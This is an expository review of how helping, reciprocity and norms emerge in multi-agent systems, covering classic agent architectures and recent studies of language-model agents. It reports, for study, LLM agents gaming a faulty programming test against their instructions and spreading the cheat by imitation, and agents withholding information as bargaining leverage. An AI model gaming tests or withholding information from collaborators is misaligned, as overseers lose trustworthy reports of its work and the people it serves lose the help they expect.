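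Mohamed and Huhns cite this survival advantage but do not mention that individuals tended to stop giving when Cecconi and Parisi let them decide whether to give. This omission is serious because Mohamed and Huhns's argument that the store meets all their conditions for benevolence relies partly on agents contributing willingly. They do suggest giving larger contributors priority when they use the store, which may well keep agents contributing, but for instrumental reasons.

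### Sharing among language-model agents

Developers have since built stores of this kind for language-model agents. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which agents use a central store of past queries and responses. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) tested a store of step-by-step records of what agents saw and did while completing tasks. Agents running on 34 language models then attempted new tasks in a text-based household simulation. At any step, an agent could look up a record from a similar situation.

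The agents completed 47% of the tasks without the store and 55% with it. They completed 64% when a ranking program, trained to predict which records would help, chose among the records. The average number of steps fell from 11.8 to 10.3 with the ranking program. On a set of web-browsing tasks the gain was much smaller, from 18% to 20%.

The household results also differ from those on the simulated road, where one helper is as good as another and about half are enough. Three contributors supplied 98.6% of the stored records, yet 31.8% of the records that agents retrieved came from the other 31. Results kept improving as the store grew. A group that stops adding contributors once it seems to have enough may therefore miss records that only the others could supply. But the software added successful records to the store automatically, so no agent had to decide whether to share. Kim and colleagues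 measured the benefit only for the agents that used the store, and they name incentives for contributors as an important open problem.

Maintaining and reading a shared store also takes work. In *PerMIT* (2026), up to 90 agents built a shared knowledge base for telecom tasks and reviewed each other's entries. The reviewing work per agent stayed roughly level as the community grew from 24 to 90. With 90 agents, all three models did better on average than without shared knowledge, although across community sizes the gains were statistically significant for only two. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) studied teams of agents that exchanged files and short summaries. Reading this material accounted for 1.7–3.7% of the total cost of a task with Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.7–17.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The agents evidently found it useful, since they imported shared files 5,237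 times in 720 runs.

An agent can also contribute to a shared store without meaning to help anyone. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store that the instructions presented as a place for each agent's own work. Nothing told the agents that others existed. Two of them each held half of a calculation and needed the other half to finish. Both reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store instead, the two never both reached the right answer.

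Such help is not benevolence as Mohamed and Huhns define it, since the agents did not intend to benefit a society they had not been told about. The benefit depended on ordinary working habits. Some models always saved intermediate results, while others never did. GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when they were instructed to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 after Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted that instruction. A designer who wants agents to share by-products of their work may have more success adjusting such habits than appealing to goodwill.

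Deliberate sharing is less reliable, even when the sender loses nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten agents complete tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents kept their own copy of any piece they sent and paid no penalty for sending it, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Among eight models released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79% of the maximum revenue. It answered nearly all requests and sent some pieces that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% and its more capable o3 only 17%. When the software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. Its agents had been withholding information, which they often described in their reasoning as something to bargain with.

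*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) similarly found that models facing a social dilemma fell into egoistic and altruistic types, and that changing the prompt did not alter this division. In an open system, the share of helpers would then depend largely on which models the agents' owners choose. The operator of a shared store cannot choose the models, but can pay for contributions. When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a completed task for each piece they sent, o3's output almost tripled. The bonus made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely.

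## How helping, or cheating, becomes a norm

Mohamed and Huhns call benevolence a societal norm once many members of a society practise it, even though nobody punishes an agent for not helping. Voluntary help cannot be a norm if norms need punishment to sustain them.

### Common behaviour and maintained behaviour

Many researchers who simulate agents, including Mohamed and Huhns, identify norms by how common a behaviour is. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), they usually say that a norm has emerged when a certain share of the population has adopted a behaviour. The share they require ranges from 35% to 100%. If half the cars on a road remove mattresses, the road therefore has a norm of helping by the lowest threshold but not by the highest. A threshold also cannot distinguish a norm from behaviour caused by shared circumstances. For example, every animal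 in a dry landscape may drink at the same water source only because there is no other.

In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues discuss Robert Axelrod's 1986 definition, which makes the existence of a norm a matter of degree. A norm is stronger the more regularly people behave as it requires and the more often those caught doing otherwise are punished. Removing mattresses from the road would not be a norm by this definition, however many drivers did it, because drivers who didn't would not often be punished.

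Anagnou and Salge adopt an idea from Westra and colleagues' research on animals, which calls a pattern socially maintained if individuals keep to it because of how others react when they do or don't. These reactions include praise, inclusion, status and teaching as well as retaliation. For example, the maintainers of a shared code library may thank by name everyone who repairs a fault, and reproach nobody who doesn't. If people would stop making repairs without the thanks, the group is maintaining the practice by praise alone.

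Praise works only on an agent that acts as if praise mattered to it, and there is some evidence that language models do. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which Bito and colleagues placed models in a simulated meeting where the other participants argued for one answer to a question with no correct answer. Five of the six models gave in more often when they had a social reason to, such as a named ballot, a vote that would count in a performance review, or colleagues they would keep working with. Because the colleagues were only text, the experiment shows a sensitivity to social pressure that other agents could exploit, but it doesn't show a working norm. Anagnou and Salge also warn that a language-model agent may apologise and promise to change without changing what it does.

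Benevolence is also hard to count as a norm. An agent that helps because of how others react seems to help for the praise, which is instrumental adoption in Castelfranchi's sense. But if it helps out of goodwill, others' reactions do not explain its conduct, so the help is not socially maintained. Internalisation is probably the best solution. Anagnou and Salge accept as norms patterns that outlast the reactions that once maintained them. A driver who used to get praise for clearing the road may now clear it when nobody is watching. The praise explains how the driver came to care, but the driver no longer helps to get it.

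### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that an experimenter can run on any group of agents without knowing how the agents work inside:

1. Regularity: the behaviour becomes more uniform across the population.
2. Social maintenance: the behaviour disappears when the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other. If it persists, it still counts if the same community maintained it earlier.
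3. Multiple equilibria: when the experimenter runs the system many times under similar conditions, different runs settle on different behaviours.

Social maintenance requires each agent to have a stake (something it acts as if it cares about) and agents to be able to improve or worsen one another's stakes. The animals at the water source do not meet this requirement.

The multiple-equilibria test excludes behaviour that competition forces on every group. High-frequency trading firms, for instance, pay heavily to react faster than their rivals. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The firms push each other to get faster, but every market of this design ends in the same race. By contrast, the pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020 settled on a range of prices across 1,000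 runs with identical settings. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Anagnou and Salge's definition also covers conventions, since agents that fail to match each other both lose. It is therefore broader than Haynes and colleagues' definition, which requires a penalty beyond the natural result of not fitting in.

Helping is regular on the road with the mattresses only because Mohamed and Huhns fixed the share of helpers. This regularity fails the maintenance test. Cars can delay each other, and each helper has a stake in arriving on time, but no car treats another differently for removing a mattress or leaving it there. Since there are no reactions to take away, the helpers would carry on as before.

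To make helping a norm on this road, a programmer would have to let cars see who helps, treat helpers in a way that affects their journeys, and change their own behaviour as a result. Suppose each car that removes a mattress then meets ten others, and the helpers among them give way to it. Each time, this saves it one cycle and barely delays the car that gives way. Removing a mattress takes 5 cycles more than avoiding it, so helping saves time overall if more than half of the other cars are helpers. Cars that copy whatever works would then take up helping when helpers are in the majority and abandon it when they are not. Runs that start with about half the cars helping could end either way, so this road could pass all three tests. If giving way took noticeable time, however, each helper would do better to leave it to others.

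### Reciprocity

Agents that return favours react to each other's conduct without any authority telling them to. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other agent's last move. In *Reciprocity*, Sen (1996) objected that tit-for-tat has no measure of how much a favour is worth. If one agent spends 5 minutes collecting another's photographs and then asks for a two-hour drive to the airport, tit-for-tat requires the other to agree. And if agents help only those who have already helped them, nobody does the first favour.

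Sen's solution was to make helping a matter of probability. An agent agrees to a request with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp((*C* − *β* × *C*_avg − *B*) / *τ*)).

*C* is what the favour would cost the helper, and *C*_avg is the average cost of the helper's own tasks. *B*, the balance between the two agents, is what the other has saved the helper so far minus what the helper's favours to the other have cost. The constant *β* sets how willing agents are to help strangers, and *τ* sets how sharply the probability falls as the cost rises. The table applies the formula with Sen's settings, *β* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.75, and an average task cost of 4.

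| Cost of the favour | The other agent owes 3 | Balance is zero | The helper owes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 79% |

Strangers do each other small favours fairly often, which gets cooperation started. An agent that keeps taking soon finds that even small requests fail.

Sen tested the rule on up to 100 agents that delivered packages from a depot along four roads. An agent could ask another that was taking the same road to carry its package, but asked only if this would save more effort than it added for the helper. Agents that always agreed to help travelled about a third less than agents that worked alone. Those that used Sen's rule did almost as well, because they came to help each other almost unconditionally. Groups that used tit-for-tat spent slightly less effort still, but some agents did much more of the work than others.

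Selfish agents, which asked for help and never gave any, did better than agents working alone. They did worse than the reciprocators when each agent had 500 deliveries, but a selfish minority of 25% did better when there were only a few, because each reciprocator had to learn about each selfish agent for itself and had too little time to recover the loss. Gossip would shorten this learning. The rule also depends on agents being able to recognise each other. In an open system, a selfish agent could reset its balance to zero by returning under a new name.

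Reciprocal help comes close to passing the maintenance test, because a reciprocator that stops giving soon stops receiving. The selfish agents kept refusing even when it hurt them, but only because Sen had programmed them to. Reciprocal help has more trouble with the multiple-equilibria test. Under strict reciprocity, a group in which nobody helps would stay that way, but Sen's random first favours make that outcome very unlikely. Every group of reciprocators therefore probably ends up helping, which makes the help less of a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition.

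### Conventions from repeated encounters

Agents can also settle on a common behaviour without keeping track of who did what. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies agents that meet at random and choose between two actions, such as keeping left and keeping right. Each agent gets 1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't. Under the "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent chooses whichever action has earned it more in total. For example, an agent that matched in two of five encounters when keeping left (a total of −1) and two of three when keeping right (a total of 1) will now keep right. This makes keeping right slightly more rewarding for the agents it meets next, so a small chance lead can grow until everyone keeps right. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that in a class of games the rule eventually brings the whole population to a convention that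 each agent has reason to accept.

They also consider a game in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −3. Cooperation is a rational convention here in the sense that it guarantees each agent 1 instead of −2. But when they define rational conventions, they assume that a central authority guarantees compliance. Without one, an agent that defects while the others cooperate gains 2, whereas an agent that keeps left when everyone else keeps right loses 2. Helping is usually more like this game than like choosing a side of the road.

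Populations of language-model agents form conventions too. Anagnou and Salge analyse a 2025 experiment in which Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not, so agents choosing at random would lose 35 points per encounter on average. Each agent could see its last five encounters. The researchers prompted it to maximise its points but did not tell it that it belonged to a population. The populations reliably agreed on a name, and different runs settled on different names, so the result passes all three tests. It passes the multiple-equilibria test only weakly, because populations strongly favoured certain names even though individual agents did not.

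In a 2026 follow-up, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word in a pair, then used those probabilities to simulate larger populations. As populations grew, the shared preference became stronger, until every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In a large open system where most agents run on a few models, training might therefore settle many conventions in advance.

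Ashery and colleagues gave their agents an incentive to agree by awarding points. Deployed agents often have less definite goals. For example, a purchasing agent may have instructions to get a good deal, while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments with explicit points cannot show which norms such agents would form.

### Agents that give way out of guilt

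In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2022) gave agents a concern for others and let them learn norms at a simulated crossroads. When two cars are about to enter the same spot, each can go or stop. If both go, they crash and each gets −6. If only one goes, it gets 5, while the other loses an amount that grows with its waiting time, up to 6. Each car keeps a running estimate of how well going and stopping have worked in a given situation. It passes these estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so the learning survives after it leaves. Going is at first neither required nor forbidden, but it becomes an obligation or a prohibition.

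With equal traffic on both roads, north–south cars learned to go and east–west cars to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs. The opposite rule emerged in the other 492. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, its cars got the right of way, which kept the average delay down. This rule took about 25,000 time steps to emerge. When Mashayekhi and colleagues then made the east–west road the busier one, the cars reversed the rule within about 6,000 steps.

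A fixed right of way can leave a car on the other road waiting for a long time. Once the rule had settled, Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore added a penalty that they call guilt:

guilt = −*β* × max(other car's cost − own cost − *c*, 0).

The strength of guilt, *β*, is set to 0.5, and the inequality that a car tolerates, *c*, is set to 4. If the other car has lost 6 by waiting and this car has lost nothing, going first brings a guilt of −1. The car adds this to the value it attaches to going first, which lowers that value, and after enough such encounters it gives way.

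With guilt, the number of cars that waited six steps, the longest delay, fell from 650 to 425. The average journey took 19.98 steps, compared with 24.53 under traffic lights that respond to arriving cars and 22.65 under an earlier system in which a central program recommends norms. Guilt can explain very little of this advantage. It saved a total of 425 steps among cars that waited four steps or more. There were about 3,500 of these cars, at most 1% of the traffic, so at least 350,000 cars must have passed. The saving is about a thousandth of a step per car, and the learned right of way accounts for almost all the rest.

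The two behaviours also differ as norms. The right of way varies between runs, and the threat of a crash maintains it. Giving way to a car that has waited too long fails the maintenance test, just as removing mattresses does. Other cars don't treat a car any worse for refusing, and its only penalty is the guilt its programmers installed. The cars also have to report their costs truthfully. In an open system, an agent could get others to give way by exaggerating how long it had waited.

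### How cheating spreads

Social pressure can also maintain harmful behaviour. Haynes and colleagues describe army officers who broke the law by fighting duels because they felt obliged to defend their honour that way. Anagnou and Salge cite Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. Among language-model agents, a bad example can spread even without punishment.

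*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the record labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected.

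Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 33% cheated in the first round when working in teams, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With this sentence added, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, and with it removed, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. If agents cheated independently in the first round, about 80% of teams of four and nearly every team of 16 would have at least one cheat in the record after that round.

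Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So how far cheating spreads depends heavily on which models the agents run on.

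Vaid's main explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents can also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, which would explain why many copied cheats that had been disapproved of. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

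Cheating also spread when nothing in the record was labelled. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this may not be imitation of cheats, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents were more likely to cheat again if they went on to a new problem in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of those that had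 seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

Vaid describes the accepted cheat as a group norm, in the psychological sense of what others do and get away with. It has not passed Anagnou and Salge's maintenance test, because an automated check accepted the cheat and the agents did not reward each other for cheating or penalise honesty. When teammates did react, they opposed cheating. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one recorded as accepted, so the official verdict evidently influenced them more than the warning did.

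Mohamed and Huhns hoped that helping would also spread by example. Vaid's agents do follow examples, but an agent that copies a cheat gets its own code through the test, while a car that copies a helper arrives later. Helping would probably spread as easily as cheating only if helpers also got credit in the record, for instance if repairing a shared file counted as accepted work.

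## How an agent recognises, accepts and sometimes violates a norm

Many of Vaid's agents cheated although their instructions forbade it. Most researchers on normative multi-agent systems tried to build agents that understand norms, usually follow them and occasionally break one for a good reason, rather than agents that cannot break rules.

### Why build an agent that can break rules

For example, a program might steer a delivery robot on a university campus. The depot, the library and the sports hall stand around a courtyard. A trip between any two of them takes 8 minutes across the courtyard and 15 by road. The university bars robots from the courtyard. The designer could ensure that the robot never breaks this rule by deleting the courtyard from its map.

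Leaving the courtyard off the robot's map works until rules conflict. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004) gives three reasons why a model of norms must cover deliberate violation. An agent's own goals can conflict with a norm, the norms of one society can conflict with each other, and an agent can belong to several societies at once. If a contract requires the robot to bring a parcel to the library within ten minutes, and only the route across the courtyard is fast enough, the robot has to break either the contract or the campus rule. Without the courtyard on its map, it will always break the contract, even if being late does far more harm than crossing.

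Rule-makers also fail to foresee cases. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see family. On the campus, someone might collapse in the sports hall while a robot with a defibrillator stands at the depot. A norm can include exceptions, which López y López and colleagues list among its parts, along with the agents it addresses, those it benefits, the context, the required goals, the rewards and the punishments. A careful rule-maker would exempt emergencies, but nobody can list every exception in advance.

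An agent also needs to recognise when others violate a norm. If a courtyard is missing from a robot's map, the robot cannot tell that another robot crossing the courtyard is breaking a rule, so it cannot report the violation or take it into account when choosing partners.

An agent that can break a rule for a good reason can also break it for a bad one. López y López and colleagues concede that letting agents break norms may be undesirable in software, but reply that norms cause some conflicts as well as preventing others. A designer can also make some rules impossible to break and leave others to the agent. The designer could limit the robot's motor to a safe speed, for example, but let its program decide whether to obey the rule about the courtyard.

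### From hearing of a norm to acting on it

In 2000, Castelfranchi, Dignum, Jonker and Treur described an agent of this kind, which they called "deliberative". A deliberate normative agent represents norms explicitly and decides whether to follow or violate them. It deals with a norm in five steps:

1. It learns that a standard of behaviour exists.
2. It decides whether the standard is really a norm, and not just a habit or somebody's wish.
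3. It decides whether to adopt the norm as a goal.
4. It decides whether to comply in the situation at hand.
5. It adjusts its goals and plans.

An agent can learn of a norm from a message or by watching others. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes EMIL-A, an agent design with separate modules for recognising, adopting, complying with and enforcing norms. An EMIL-A agent keeps updating each norm's salience, which is how prominent the norm seems in the relevant group. For example, a robot built this way might notice that other robots take the long road and that people scold a robot that doesn't.

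For the second step, Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum proposed several tests in 1998. An agent first checks whether the new standard follows from a norm it already recognises. If not, it checks whether the issuer is entitled to make norms on this subject, in this context and for agents like itself. The agent must also not believe that the issuer is only pursuing a private interest. For example, the campus security office can close the courtyard to robots, but a rival delivery company cannot. These tests are hard to apply in an open system, because a newcomer may not know who has authority and anyone can send an official-looking message.

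An agent can recognise a norm without accepting it. Conte and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent accepts a norm only if it believes that complying will serve one of its own goals, which applies the idea of goal adoption to norms. The goal might be to avoid a fine or to keep access to the campus, and some agents might simply want to respect norms. The condition excludes agents that accept a norm merely because an authority issued it, but it excludes little else until one specifies the agent's goals.

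López y López and colleagues apply a similar condition to a whole set of norms, when an agent considers joining a society. The agent joins if

importance of the goals that membership helps ≥ importance of the goals that its duties hinder.

Suppose access to the campus helps the robot with deliveries worth 8 to it, and the campus rules hinder shortcuts worth 3. The robot joins and adopts the rules, although it may still break one later. Joining can also bring duties that outlast the original goal. For example, an agent that joins a credit bureau to borrow money cannot leave until it has repaid the loan. The condition is too strict for an agent that intends to cheat. Duties it plans to ignore will not hinder its goals, so it may have more reason to join than an honest agent.

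Agents also differ in how often they reconsider a norm. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) distinguishes agents that adopt a norm once and then follow it wherever it applies from agents that reconsider it before every action. A robot of the first kind would leave the defibrillator at the depot. A robot of the second kind could make an exception, but it would also have to reconsider the norm about the courtyard on every ordinary trip.

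In the design of Castelfranchi and colleagues, norms act as "meta-goals", which are goals about how the agent runs its own deliberation. They can influence it at four points, which the delivery robot can illustrate:

- When the robot generates goals, a norm to report spills gives it a goal it would not otherwise have had.
- When it selects among goals, a norm about deadlines can put an urgent parcel ahead of recharging.
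- When it generates plans, the no-entry rule can stop it from working out routes through the courtyard.
- When it selects a plan, it can prefer the route that breaks fewer norms.

The design specifies which decisions the agent must make, but gives no procedure for the hardest one, which is whether to comply. Later researchers proposed such procedures, mostly for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.

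### Norms among beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are outcomes it might pursue, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) describe the basic cycle in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*. The agent observes its surroundings and updates its beliefs, works out which desires it could achieve, selects some of them and commits to plans for achieving them. Programmers usually write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition under which it applies and a list of steps.

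Nothing in this cycle refers to other agents' expectations. A programmer could add norms as further desires, but Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg argued in 2002 for representing desires, obligations and norms separately from each other and from goals, with the agent forming its goals from all three. This also makes conflicts easier to handle. For example, someone may want to smoke after dinner in a restaurant that forbids it. A program can't store both "smoke" and "do not smoke" in a consistent set of goals, but it can store the first as a desire and the second as an obligation, then choose between them.

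Early designs enforced a norm by removing every plan that might break it. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that this restricts an agent more than the norm requires. In their example, software assistants help a team of emergency workers respond to a flood. One plan is to isolate a high-risk area, evacuate everyone to another area and reroute traffic. A norm forbids evacuating people to an area that is currently unsafe. Removing the plan would leave people in the flood, so the agent Meneguzzi and colleagues designed rules out only unsafe destinations. If it cannot reach its goal while respecting all the norms, it violates norms selectively, a few at a time. For the delivery robot, the no-entry rule would likewise exclude one route to the library and leave the delivery plan intact.

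### A fixed order between obligations and desires

BOID, which Broersen and colleagues introduced in 2001, adds obligations to an agent's beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component contains conditional rules, such as "if the robot has a parcel, deliver it on time". The agent applies rules in order of priority and skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already accepted. The order determines the agent's type. A social agent applies its obligations before its desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse.

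Suppose the robot is at the depot at 9:40 with a parcel due at the library by 10:00. By road it would arrive at 9:55, so it has no reason to enter the courtyard. Just before it leaves, it learns that someone has collapsed in the sports hall and that the defibrillator it carries is needed there by 9:50. It would reach the hall at 9:55 by road, but at 9:48 across the courtyard.

Suppose the programmer has entered helping in an emergency as a desire. The social robot first accepts its obligations to deliver the parcel and to stay out of the courtyard. The desire to help then conflicts with the no-entry rule, so the robot rejects it and the patient gets no defibrillator, though the parcel arrives on time. The selfish robot accepts the desire first and crosses the courtyard to help. But because it puts desires before obligations, it would also cross the courtyard on any other day to save its battery.

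The programmer could enter the emergency as an obligation instead, which seems closer to how people think of it. Two obligations then conflict, so ranking obligations above desires does not decide between them. BOID also lets the programmer rank individual rules, so it can produce the right answer here. However, the programmer has to anticipate which rules will conflict, and the ranking does not account for how long anything takes.

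### Weighing deadlines and sanctions

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language for BDI agents that schedule their plans around norms. An obligation has a deadline and a sanction for missing it, while a prohibition has a sanction for each violation. An obligation is as important to the agent as avoiding its sanction, so an obligation without a sanction has no weight. In the paper's example, a researcher who owes a conference some reviews may drop them if a family emergency comes up, and accept being blacklisted by the conference.

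The agent goes through its possible plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It rejects a plan that would violate a prohibition more important than the plan's goal. It also rejects a plan that would make it miss the deadline of one it has already accepted. Some plans can run at the same time, as when a robot sends a message while driving. Others must run alone, and the agent orders these by deadline.

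In the emergency, the robot's choice depends on how it ranks helping the patient, avoiding the penalty for a late parcel and avoiding the penalty for entering the courtyard. Suppose its program takes the road to the library if there is time and otherwise proposes the courtyard.

| Priorities, highest first | What the robot does | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, late parcel, courtyard | Reaches the hall at 9:48, then crosses again and reaches the library at 9:56 | Two for entering the courtyard |
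| Patient, courtyard, late parcel | Reaches the hall at 9:48, then gives up on the parcel's deadline | One for entering the courtyard, one for the late parcel |
| Courtyard, patient, late parcel | Takes the road and reaches the library at 9:55, without helping the patient | None |

After helping the patient, the robot has 12 minutes left, too few for the road. Whether it crosses a second time depends on which penalty it ranks higher. BOID's social and selfish agents correspond to particular rankings in N-2APL, but N-2APL also handles mixed rankings and checks whether the robot can do both jobs in time.

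To keep the calculation manageable, Alechina and colleagues assume that one goal of higher priority outweighs any number of goals of lower priority. This seems right when the choice is between a patient and a parcel, but a robot that ranks the courtyard penalty just above the late-parcel penalty would let a hundred parcels arrive late to avoid crossing the courtyard once. The agent could instead give everything a numerical value and choose the set of plans with the highest total. Alechina and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases as the number of plans grows. Their own procedure takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of plans, but it can miss the best schedule. If one long errand and two short ones have equal priority and the long one leaves no time for the others, the agent may choose the long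 one and complete one errand instead of two.

They also leave out prohibitions that expire at a set time, such as a rule that closes the courtyard until 11:00. The agent would then have to consider waiting as well as crossing, and they show that this makes scheduling intractable too. The agent also needs to know in advance exactly how long each plan takes, which a delivery robot in a crowd does not know.

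### Changing a plan in order to comply

People often comply with a norm by doing something extra, such as buying a ticket before they board a train. According to Winikoff and colleagues, N-2APL and the other norm-aware designs they compare cannot add such steps. Their method turns each norm into a goal with three plans: violate the norm, comply with it, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. The plan for complying contains the extra step. The agent chooses among the plans by comparing their consequences. Programmers can add these goals to agents written in existing BDI languages.

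In one example, an agent has to get to work. A train ticket costs 1 unit, and the agent estimates the cost of riding without one at 1.5, based on the fine and the chance of getting caught. It multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values paying for public services. An agent that cares about sustainability and has a factor of 0.5 treats the ticket as costing 0.5 and buys it. With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent rides without one. If driving costs less than either option, the agent takes the car. In that case the norm has changed its choice of transport, because an agent unaware of the norm would have considered the train free and taken it.

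Winikoff and colleagues also list loss of reputation as a consequence of riding without a ticket. But their preference rules compare only speed, sustainability and cost, so this loss does not affect the agent's choice. The method also has trouble with prohibitions on states, such as being on the train without a ticket, because BDI languages do not normally predict which states a plan will lead to. A programmer can often forbid the preceding action instead, such as boarding without a ticket.

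For the delivery robot, the extra step might be to ask a guard for permission. If this took one minute, the robot could still reach the patient at 9:49 without breaking the rule. But somebody must have programmed in the fact that guards can give permission, just as somebody had to enter the price of the ticket.

### How well language models recognise norms

In all these designs, a programmer or another program has to put the norms into a formal language. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) argue in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* that this limits the designs to simple environments, and that language models could instead read norms directly from text and images. They tested five models with 30 short stories about five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to elderly people. The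 stories came in six versions. In five of them, a character either obeyed the norm, with or without praise, or broke it and received no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, which concerns a metanorm, a bystander scolded both the violator and the people who had failed to object.

GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew each one as a four-panel comic strip. The models answered eight questions about each story and each strip. Two questions were about what the norm was and whom it concerned, and the other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had broken the norm or been scolded. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers. External evaluators checked these answers for two of the five norms and agreed with them at least 95% of the time.

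| Model | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

GPT-4o had produced the material, which might have given it an advantage, so Chowdhury and colleagues had another program redraw the littering stories. GPT-4o still did best. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

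The metanorm stories were the hardest. With text and images combined, the median accuracy was 75%, compared with 95.8% for the other stories about violations and 90.6% for those in which the character obeyed. Even 75% is only modestly better than the 62.5% that a program would score by identifying the norm and its subject and then always answering "no", because "no" is the correct answer to three of the six yes-or-no questions. To answer fully, a model has to notice the violation, the punishment and the bystanders who did not punish, as does an agent that is supposed to enforce a metanorm.

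The high scores for ordinary norms show that the models can recognise familiar rules in short, clear stories. The test did not include unfamiliar rules or conflicts between norms, and the models did not have to decide what to do. The test mainly covers the second step in the 2000 design.

### Norms in a program, a prompt or a trained model

The difference between an explicit norm and one in a prompt is clearest when norms conflict. In N-2APL, the programmer ranks the patient above the courtyard, and the robot applies this ranking every time. Anyone can look up the two priorities to see why it crossed. If the owner of a language-model agent writes "stay out of the courtyard except in an emergency", the model has to decide what counts as an emergency. This is useful in cases nobody thought to rank, such as the failure of a freezer full of laboratory samples. But the decision may depend on details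 of the wording, as it did among Vaid's agents.

Putting norms in a prompt also makes it harder to check where they come from. A language-model agent receives its owner's rules and other agents' messages as text, and another agent can phrase its message as a rule. Conte and colleagues' tests of authority would help, but the model has to apply them by its own judgement. An explicit agent can have a fixed list of who may issue norms, although it can still accept a forged message.

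Norms that a model absorbs in training apply without anyone having to state them. A campus robot might let an elderly person through a door first, even though no one wrote a rule about doors. But the robot's owner has no list of these norms and cannot simply delete one that doesn't suit the campus.

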